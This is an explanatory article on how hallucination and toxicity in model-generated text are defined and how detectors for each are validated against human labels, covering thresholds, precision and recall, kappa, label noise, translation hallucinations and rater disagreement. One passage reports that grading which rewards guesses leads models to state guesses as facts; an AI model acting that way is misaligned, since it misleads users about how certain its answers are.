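# Hallucination and Toxicity in Generated Text, and How Detectors for Each Are Validated

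## What are hallucination and toxicity detectors, and what does it mean to validate one?

Language models and machine translation systems can produce fluent text that contains hallucinations or toxicity. A hallucination is content that is false or that the source does not support. Toxicity is language that human readers judge to be rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning under a stated definition. Developers generate far more text than people can read, so they rely on detectors, which are automatic methods that score or flag an output for one of these failures. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others are LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to label outputs. Validating a detector means finding out how well its flags match human judgement.

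Suppose someone gives a model a notice that the town library closes at 6 pm on Fridays, then asks when the library closes on Friday. The model might produce any of these four outputs.

| Output | Hallucinated? | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| The library closes at 6 pm on Fridays. | No | No |
| Good question! The library closes at 8 pm on Fridays, so you have plenty of time. | Yes | No |
| It closes at 6 pm, as even an idiot like you could have read. | No | Yes |
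| It closes at 8 pm, you idiot. | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can check the notice to see whether the closing time is wrong. The insult is toxic because readers find it demeaning, but readers can disagree about that, and checking the notice wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Researchers define each failure differently, but all of their work keeps this division. A hallucination detector must check text against evidence, or a stand-in for it, while a toxicity detector must predict how people will react to the text. Even a flawless toxicity detector would therefore pass a polite answer that gives the wrong closing time, and a flawless hallucination detector would pass an accurate insult.

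### From a score to a flag

Most detectors give each output a score. Someone chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every output whose score falls on the wrong side of it.

The best-known toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained on online comments. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and researchers have often counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explained that a higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is more abusive. They treated the scores as calibrated, which would mean that about seven in ten texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the scores don't correspond to any interpretable quantity in the world. It adds that researchers had validated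 thresholds for particular collections of text, but in practice each study chose its own threshold and didn't document the choice. If so, a threshold of 0.5 means little unless it has been checked on the kind of text being studied.

Hallucination scores have the same problem. A common one measures how much wording an answer shares with a short reference answer, and several studies have treated answers as hallucinated when the overlap fell below 0.3 or 0.5. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, on 900 answers that a person had labelled. The thresholds that agreed best with the human labels lay between 0.03 and 0.07. They were probably this low because the references are short and models tend to answer in whole sentences. The best threshold was also lowest for the model with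 the longest answers. Choosing a threshold on the same answers used for the test also makes the detector look more accurate than it is. When Valjakka and colleagues chose the threshold on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest, agreement fell for all three models whose answers they had collected.

A looser threshold catches more failures but also flags more sound outputs. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of threshold as a policy decision. This seems right, because no formula can settle how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one insult.

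### Comparing flags with human labels

Guerdan and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Evaluators collect a sample of outputs, ask several people to rate each one, and merge the ratings into a single label per output. They then run the detector on the same sample, count how often it agrees with those labels, and record the counts in a confusion matrix, a table with one cell for each combination of detector flag and human label.

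Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are hallucinated. The prevalence, or share of outputs with the failure, is 1%. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and 5% of the 9,900 sound outputs.

| | Hallucinated (human label) | Sound (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of failing outputs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that have the failure, is 90 of 585, or 15%, even though the other two figures look respectable. Sound outputs outnumber hallucinated ones 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-positive rate produces five or six false flags for every correct one.

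Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector gets right, does not show this. The detector is right on 9,495 outputs, or 95%. A detector that never flags anything is right on 9,900, or 99%, even though it finds no hallucinations.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting cut the false-positive rate to 0.5% and recall to 60%, the detector would make 60 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Precision would rise to 55%, but the number of missed hallucinations would rise from 10 to 40. Many papers combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean. F1 is 0.26 for the original setting. It does not include the 9,405 sound outputs that the detector correctly left unflagged.

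Precision and F1 also depend on how common the failure is, which varies widely. In *HalluScan* (2026), 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions were hallucinated, compared with 93% of answers in a scientific domain. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 32% on the commonsense answers and over 99% on the scientific ones. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common the failure is, because each uses only one column of the matrix.

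AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random failing output as worse than a random sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ordering. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the threshold in use is a good one.

The best metric for choosing between two detectors depends on how the detector will be used. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of which violated a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on both accuracy and F1. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it has higher balanced accuracy (0.81, against 0.75 for B), which is the average of the share of failing outputs that a judge flags and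 the share of sound outputs that it passes. Their argument is sound for their purpose, which is to compare how often models fail, because a judge multiplies the true difference between two models' failure rates by its recall minus its false-positive rate, and Judge A shrinks that difference less. A company that pays staff to read every flagged output might still reasonably choose Judge B, because it raises fewer false alarms.

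### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers who both say "sound" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random while keeping their own usual rate of positive labels. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

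In the running example, pₒ is 0.9495. The detector flags 5.85% of outputs and the human labels mark 1%, so by chance both would be positive on 0.0585 × 0.01 of the outputs and both negative on 0.9415 × 0.99. These sum to a pₑ of 0.9327, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reading kappa through disagreement. The detector and the human labels disagree on 5.05% of outputs, about three quarters of the 6.73% expected by chance. The detector that never flags has a kappa of exactly 0.

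One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. If half of the 10,000 outputs were hallucinated, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would reach a kappa of 0.85. This makes kappas hard to compare across collections with different prevalence, and a low kappa may be due more to failures being rare than to the detector being poor. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement beside kappa for this reason.

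Kappa also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly false alarms or misses. Valjakka and colleagues had several LLM judges label 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. GPT-5-mini, under one set of instructions, wrongly flagged 117 answers and missed 2 hallucinated ones. Llama-3-8B, under another set, wrongly flagged 2 and missed 117. Their kappas were similar, at 0.19 and 0.22, even though the first judge flagged far too many answers and the second missed most of the hallucinated ones.

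Cohen's kappa compares two raters who each assign one category to each item. Toxicity studies often have more raters, items that some raters skipped, and graded answers such as "toxic" and "very toxic". Krippendorff's alpha handles all of these. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can give large differences on a graded scale more weight than small ones. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) sets out the customary thresholds, by which an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable.

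### How far the human labels can be trusted

All of these figures treat the human label as the truth. How safe that assumption is depends a good deal on the type of failure. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified correct answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, annotators had only a short reference answer and sometimes needed to consult outside sources, and kappa was 0.81.

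Toxicity ratings are much less uniform. Welbl and colleagues asked at least three people to rate each of their model outputs and found an alpha of 0.49. Alpha and kappa are different statistics and the samples differ, so the size of the difference is only approximate. An alpha of 0.49 is poor by the customary cut-offs, but Welbl and colleagues called it fair and noted that earlier studies had found similar agreement. They expected experts to keep disagreeing even with a better definition. That seems right, because two readers can differ over whether a sarcastic remark is demeaning without either necessarily making a mistake. More training for raters would only partly reduce such disagreement.

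Merging such ratings into one label involves another threshold, this one applied to the human ratings. In Civil Comments, a large collection of rated online comments, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. With few raters, the label depends heavily on who they are. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating per item differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. A detector that matched the population perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on 30% of items if it were tested against the single-rater labels.

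Hallucination labels have a different weakness, because people overlook errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked summaries that earlier annotators had labelled. They had a language model propose possible errors, then checked each proposal themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled "consistent", 128 contained something the source did not support, and the number of known errors in the whole collection rose by 31%. Under the original labels, a detector that correctly flagged those errors would have been marked wrong.

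When failures are rare, even careful labelers can make enough mistakes to distort a validation. In the example of 10,000 outputs, if the labelers catch all 100 hallucinations but also mislabel 1% of the sound outputs as hallucinations, they add 99 wrong labels to the 100 right ones. If the detector flags those 99 outputs at its usual 5% rate for sound outputs, its measured recall drops from 90% to about 48%.

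### Moving to other kinds of text

A validation result applies only to the kind of text the detector was tested on. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) built a detector that reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUC of 0.977 on a general benchmark, but an F1 of 0.52 on biomedical claims. Some of that drop could come from a different share of hallucinated items, since F1 depends on that share, but Chundru and Biswas conclude that the training transferred poorly.

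This can happen when a detector learns to recognize something that merely accompanies the failure in the data it was developed on. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that use a model's internal activations. The standard test collection, RAGTruth, mixes three tasks. Human annotators had found hallucination in 86% of the texts that LLaMA-2 7B wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every structured-data text and nothing else, and it had an AUC of 0.71. The leading detector had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75 on the same collection, but one version of it ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 within single tasks. Much of the detector's apparent skill therefore probably came from recognizing the task.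 When they applied this detector and four others to a question-answering collection that none had been tuned for, every AUC fell between 0.48 and 0.55.

Toxicity detectors undergo a similar shift, from online comments to text written by models. Welbl and colleagues warned in 2021 that Perspective API was working outside its training domain when researchers ran it on model output. This shift does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reported accuracy 20% higher on GPT-3 text than on text by people. Accuracy varied more with the social group a passage was about, ranging from 41% to 100%.

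## What counts as hallucinated, and what counts as toxic?

Researchers differ widely over what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. Toxicity labels also vary with the definition that raters receive and with who the raters are.

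### Contradicting a source and adding to it

The best-known division of hallucinations comes from research on summarization. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four from automatic systems and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators read each summary and marked any words that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

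The annotators then sorted the unsupported words by where they came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival, and one system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office both appear in the article, but the article does not support the claim that combines them. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from outside the article. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

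Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept both terms but redefined them so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China, a summary that says China has begun clinical trials is an extrinsic one.

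The two versions can put the same error in different categories. Maynez and colleagues classify calling Khan a former mayor as intrinsic, but it would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' version, because the article doesn't establish whether Khan had ever been mayor. Maynez and colleagues classify "Nigel Goldsmith" as extrinsic, but it is arguably intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' version, because the article gives the candidate's first name as Zac. Two papers' figures for intrinsic hallucination are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

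Under either version, a hallucination can be true. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked the same word in it. By that rule, 73% to 79% of each system's summaries were hallucinated, and so were 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written theirs as introductory sentences for the articles, so they often included true details that the rest of the article did not repeat. They misused the article's own material in 7% of summaries, compared with 17% to 20% for the systems.

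The annotators also checked whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, using Wikipedia and web searches where the article didn't help. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Most of its hallucinated summaries were therefore untrue as well as unfaithful. These systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the definitions. Maynez and colleagues argued that true additions are acceptable if they improve a summary. Ji and colleagues noted that most researchers were more cautious, because nobody can verify an addition from the source alone.

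Newer surveys have added categories without settling what counts as a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction and a newer one between factuality and faithfulness, and describes the lack of a unified framework as a significant obstacle to benchmarking. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines hallucination unusually broadly, counting even a true statement if no single item in the model's training data supports it. The survey's reason is that the model's reasoning has failed even though the output happens to be right. Outsiders would find this definition hard to apply because they would have to search the training data. Read literally, it would also count a correct conclusion that a model drew by combining two documents, if neither supported it alone.

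### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Many question-answering benchmarks supply only a short reference answer, so many labels depend on whether an answer has to be supported or merely true. Valjakka and colleagues wrote the two criteria as formulas. In a simplified notation, let R be the reference and c any one claim in the model's answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim. An answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim c for which

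Faithfulness criterion: R ⊭ c

Factual-correctness criterion: R ⊨ ¬c, or c is verifiable and not true

"Verifiable" here means specific enough to check, such as a name, a date or a number. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Answer | What it contains | Faithfulness criterion | Factual-correctness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | The correct answer alone | Sound | Sound |
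| Paris, founded in 1887. | The correct answer and a false detail | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Lyon. | A wrong answer | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine. | The correct answer and a true detail missing from the reference | Hallucinated | Sound |

The answer with the founding date fails the faithfulness criterion because the reference gives no date, and the factual-correctness criterion because the date is wrong, even though it names the right city. "Lyon" contradicts the reference, so it fails both criteria.

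The criteria give different results only for the claim about the Seine. The claim is true, but the faithfulness criterion counts it as a hallucination because the one-word reference doesn't support it. A model that gives longer answers will therefore look worse under this criterion than an equally accurate model that gives short ones. Valjakka and colleagues found that LLM judges with faithfulness instructions flagged many answers that a person had judged correct.

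The better criterion depends on the task. If a model summarizes a patient's medical record and adds a true statement about the disease that isn't in the record, a doctor could think the statement came from the record. Faithfulness is the right test there, and Valjakka and colleagues accept it for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. In a general-knowledge quiz, the reference is only an answer key, so it makes little sense to penalize a model for adding true facts that the key omits.

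The factual-correctness criterion counts any answer that contradicts the reference as hallucinated, even when the answer is correct and the reference is wrong. It also misses vague falsehoods that don't contradict the reference, because they contain nothing specific to check.

Liu and colleagues try to bring all such criteria under one definition. They ask researchers to state what counts as true (the "reference world"), what information the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output is hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the answer is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over outside knowledge and correct if it doesn't.

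The definition also covers models that act as agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If the agent tries to click "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. Reading the page correctly but choosing a bad action is a planning error, which Liu and colleagues do not count as hallucination.

Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't quite cover all the earlier ones, although they present it as doing so. It counts only false claims, whereas the faithfulness criterion also counts unsupported ones. In one of their examples, a model invents a capital city for the fictional country of Freedonia and adds that the country has two million people. They label the population figure "unknown", so that figure alone would not make the answer a hallucination. Annotators following Maynez and colleagues would have marked it as extrinsic.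 Researchers therefore also need to say how they treat claims that they can neither confirm nor refute.

### Detachment in translation

A translation should convey what its source means, so nearly every translation error is unfaithful to some degree. Under the broad definition, "hallucination" would mean little more than "mistake". Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, therefore reserve the word for translations that are detached from the source. They distinguish three kinds, shown here with examples from a German-to-English system.

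| Kind | What the German sentence means | What the system produced |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory: it wrongly repeats words or phrases | "Aporia" is the term for a case where the rules make compromise impossible. | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached: it is fluent but mostly unrelated to the source | Bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. | A sentence placing a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station" |
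| Fully detached: it is fluent and entirely unrelated to the source | Go up to the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel at the view. | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations, which Guerreiro and colleagues had selected mainly because automatic detectors gave them suspicious scores. The translators found 294 hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. Another 1,073 translations had other errors, including omissions and wrong names or dates. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude wrong names from hallucinations because a wrong name is still a translation, though an incorrect one, of part of the source.

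They also offer evidence that hallucinations differ from other errors. A hallucination usually triggered several detectors, while most other errors triggered only one. This supports the distinction, but the same detectors helped select the sample, so it is not neutral.

Researchers disagree about which translation errors count as hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues (2018) had sometimes counted omissions. Ji and colleagues call it an intrinsic hallucination when a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday is translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." Guerreiro and colleagues would treat the wrong name, at least, as a mistranslation.

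Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, turned the idea of detachment into instructions for annotators. HalOmi is a collection of labelled translations in 18 directions between languages, and it defines hallucinated content as completely unrelated to the input. When a word in the translation is wrong, the annotator looks for a source word that it might correspond to and asks three questions:

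- Do the two words belong to the same general category of meaning?
- Do they have any semantic connection?
- Is there a reasonable theory of how the source word could have led to the wrong word?

The word is a hallucination only if the answer to all three questions is no. "Jerry" would pass the first question because Jerry and Michael are both personal names, so the error would be a mistranslation. The hotel in the Stockholm example would probably fail all three, because nothing in a complaint about ticket prices suggests a hotel. The third question depends heavily on the annotator's imagination, so an inventive annotator will find fewer hallucinations than a strict one.

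HalOmi also grades severity. One or two hallucinated words make a word-level hallucination, three or more make a partial one, and a full hallucination covers all but perhaps a word or two of the translation. HalOmi is broader than the scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues in counting even a single unrelated word as a hallucination. Annotators grade omissions separately on the same scale.

Dale and colleagues discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language. They argued that such text doesn't mislead readers, who can see at once that it is bad, and that a detector can recognize it without the source. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, take the opposite view for large language models. Because these models are instructed to translate, Wu and colleagues count failures to follow the instruction as hallucinations, such as leaving the text untranslated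 or using the wrong language. They also count additions and repetition.

This choice has a large effect on the results. In the collection that Wu and colleagues built, 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations were outputs in the wrong language, while 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's were additions. HalOmi's rule would have removed more than two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's cases but less than a third of Qwen3-Max's, so it could change which model looks worse. Both kinds of failure matter, but it seems better to count them separately. A reader who expects Japanese will notice Chinese immediately but is much less likely to notice an invented detail. For example, one model translated a sentence about getting a TV box into Chinese and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, an online store.

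### Abstaining and hedging

Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as hallucinated when a model is asked for the capital of France. The answer is unhelpful, but it asserts nothing false. Liu and colleagues agree that a model with a poor picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although it still fails the task.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the share of questions the model answered. A benchmark that scores only correct answers creates the opposite problem, because a guess sometimes earns a point and admitting ignorance never does. According to Liu and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues (2025) see this kind of grading during training as a major reason models state guesses as facts.

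Abstaining can also be the correct answer. Some benchmark questions have "unknown" as their reference answer, and in one set of instructions, Valjakka and colleagues told LLM judges to count any confident, specific answer to such a question as a hallucination.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues argue that labelers shouldn't treat "X is likely true" as "X is true". They exclude the first statement from their definition because nothing could show it to be false, but they include "X is 70% likely to be true", which they consider falsifiable. However, a single case can't falsify the 70% claim either. Testing it would take many claims made with the same confidence, and would measure the model's calibration rather than the truth of any one answer.

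A hedge may make little practical difference to users. Someone who reads that the library "probably" closes at 8 pm may still arrive after its actual closing time of 6. Labelers could put hedged errors in a separate category so that readers of a study can decide whether to include them.

### How Perspective API defines toxicity

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Besides the main toxicity score, the system scores comments for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* criticizes Jigsaw for defining each of these attributes in only one sentence, without explaining how they relate to one another or to toxicity as a whole.

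Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. *Bye Bye Perspective API* found that the instructions for the people who labelled the training data joined these conditions with "or". Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced Perspective, also used "or". With "or", a cheerful comment full of swearing could count as toxic because it is rude, even if nobody would leave over it, and so could a polite but tiresome comment that makes people leave. The training labels therefore probably mark more comments as toxic than the published definition would.

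Definitions of toxicity also differ in whom a comment would drive away, though this has had less attention. Perspective's published definition describes a toxic comment as likely to make "someone" leave a discussion. An article in the AI Incident Database, which describes raters placing comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", quotes a definition that uses "you" instead. A rater who would never leave a discussion over an insult, but expects that other people would, could give different answers under the two wordings.

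The prediction that people will leave is also questionable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger than others. Some people evidently stay to argue or watch. This shows that the effect depends on the reader as well as the text, but it doesn't refute a definition that requires only "someone" to leave.

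Many toxicity benchmarks use labels from the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Validating Perspective on these benchmarks can show that it has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme matches the published definition of toxicity.

### Toxicity, hate speech and unsafe content

Hate speech targets people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Shouting at a stranger about their parking is toxic but isn't hate speech. A polite argument that followers of some religion should not be allowed to rent homes is hate speech under many definitions.

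Researchers have often used Perspective to measure things it was not built for. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, some use the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, usually acknowledging that the two differ. Others use the general toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning any mismatch. The mismatch can be large. In one comparison with human labels for incivility in congressional tweets, Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

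Recent safety classifiers cover an even wider category, usually called unsafe content. Polite instructions for building a bomb are unsafe but not toxic, while friendly swearing may be toxic under some definitions without being unsafe, so a rate of unsafe outputs can't be used as a rate of toxic ones. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable classifiers, take a written policy as input each time they run, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as unsafe. Their scores mean little without the policy text.

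### Missing context

Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, whom it is about or what came before. A slur can be used as an attack, quoted by someone condemning it, or used by members of the targeted group among themselves. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites studies in which Perspective scored replies as hateful even though they opposed hate, and flagged reclaimed slurs too often. In early tests, Jigsaw itself found that "I am a gay man" received a toxic score merely because it named an identity.

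Human raters who see only an isolated sentence have the same problem. They may mark a quoted slur as toxic because nothing shows that it is a quotation. If the detector makes the same mistake, the validation will count its flag as correct. Missing context can also hide abuse. "Well done" is usually friendly but is cruel under a post about a failed exam.

For text from a language model, the context includes the user's request. A novelist might ask for an insult for a villain, and another user might receive the same insult after asking about a shop's opening hours. A rater who sees only the output can't tell these cases apart.

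*Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends that future detectors take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as inputs, and report when this information is missing. It acknowledges that this would reduce privacy, because developers would have to hold more personal data about the people involved.

### Whose judgement counts

Even with full context and a clear definition, raters disagree. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* described a collection with ratings from almost 9,000 people, in which most comments had 3 to 10 raters. A developer can turn such ratings into a majority label or keep the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the share is 0.7, but the majority label is "toxic", just as it would be if all ten had agreed.

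Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, define the quantity behind such a share as the average judgement of a whole group:

f*(x, g) = E[Y(x)], averaged over the members of group g

Here x is the text, and Y(x) is 1 if a group member finds it toxic and 0 if not. If half of a group would find a comment toxic, f* is 0.5. Measuring f* exactly would require asking the whole group, so ratings from a few people only estimate it.

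With few raters, the estimate is rough. If a share p of the group would object, an estimate from k randomly chosen members has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k. When p is 0.5 and k is 5, this is 0.05, so the typical error is about 0.22. If a comment divides the group evenly, one or four of the five raters could easily object, giving an estimate of 20% or 80%. With 100 raters, the typical error falls to 0.05.

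The share also depends on whom researchers ask. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Goyal and Kivlichan (2022), of Google and Jigsaw, and their colleagues studied how raters' identities affect their labels. According to a summary from Perspective API, identity had a statistically significant effect on how raters labelled toxicity in comments about identity, though significance alone doesn't show how large the effect was.

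Raters' beliefs may matter as well as their identity. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) describes work by Sap and colleagues (2022) on how raters' beliefs about race affect their toxicity ratings of text in African American English. It adds that comparing questionnaires with ratings gives only limited insight into how raters reach their decisions, or whether they try to set their own beliefs aside when instructed to.

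Newer datasets have many more ratings per item. DICES-350 (Aroyo et al., 2023) has over 100 safety ratings for each example and records several demographic characteristics of the raters, so researchers can estimate how different groups would respond. But the raters judged safety, so their answers are not toxicity labels in the narrower sense.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether people can predict the reaction of a group they don't belong to. They used 120 online comments, each with ratings from at least 50 members of the group it targeted. Other people then guessed what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. They tended to underestimate the share, and they did worse when guessing about a group other than their own, especially when women predicted men's answers.

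Large language models did better. For women's judgements, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. One woman's rating accurately reflects her own reaction but is a noisy guess at the group's average, while the model's estimates varied little, so the result doesn't mean that the model understood the comments better than the women did. By the formula above, the model's advantage should disappear when nearly everyone in the group agrees, because even one person's rating is then close to the average. Amin and colleagues still see a need for human raters when a group is small or narrowly defined, or when people have a right to be consulted.

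They also found that letting models reason before answering could make the estimates worse. The models tended to stop predicting how people would react and apply a set of rules instead. Human raters can make the same switch, so their instructions should specify whether to predict reactions or apply rules.

### One label or several

Someone eventually has to turn mixed ratings into one decision, because a moderator must remove a comment or leave it up, and a detector must flag an output or pass it. Combining ratings also removes some mistakes, such as careless clicks or misread sentences. When only three people rate a comment, a split vote may be mostly due to chance, and preserving it would add little.

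A single label can hide disagreement between groups of raters, however. Suppose ten people rate a comment, and only the three who belong to the group it targets find it toxic. The majority label is "not toxic", and neither that label nor the share of toxic ratings, 0.3, shows that all the raters from the targeted group objected. *Bye Bye Perspective API* argues that researchers should record systematic disagreement by raters' identity and by target group, and that a toxicity score should reflect how far people agree.

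Detailed rules can make raters agree more often, but the raters are then judging whether a text breaks the rules, and whoever wrote the rules has already decided the contested cases. That is reasonable for a company enforcing its own policy, but less so for a study that is supposed to measure how people react.

Keeping individual ratings seems better, mainly because researchers can compute a majority label from them later but can't reverse the process. Individual ratings also let researchers validate a detector separately on texts where raters agreed and texts where they were divided. If all ten raters disagree with a detector's label, the label is probably wrong, but if only six disagree, it may simply match the judgment of the other four.

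Hallucination labels involve judgement too, especially over what counts as unrelated or unsupported. The two kinds of label compare as follows.

| | Hallucination | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | The claims in the output or, in translation, its connection to the source | The language of the output and its likely effect on readers |
| Against what | A source, a reference answer or facts about the world | A stated definition or policy, or the reactions of a stated group |
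| By whom | Annotators who can consult the evidence, or translators who know both languages | Enough readers to represent the group in question |
| Context the judge needs | The source or other evidence, and a rule for unsupported claims and hedges | The speaker, the target, the earlier conversation and any request behind the output |

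## How do hallucination detectors work?

Some hallucination detectors compare an output with a source or with evidence from a search. Others look for signs that tend to accompany hallucination, such as low probabilities for the words in an answer or disagreement among repeated answers. These detectors are useful when there is no source to check, but they miss hallucinations that lack those signs, such as a false answer that the model gives every time with high probability.

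### Comparing an output with its source

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. A developer can supply the source as the first text and the output as the second, then flag the output if the probability is low. If the source is a notice that the library closes at 6 pm on Fridays, an output that gives the Friday closing time as 6 pm should get a probability near 1, and one that gives it as 8 pm should get a probability near 0.

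The order of the two texts matters. A summary that leaves out half of an article can still follow from the article, so a check from source to output ignores omissions. For translations, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, ran the check in both directions and multiplied the results:

score = P(source entails translation) × P(translation entails source)

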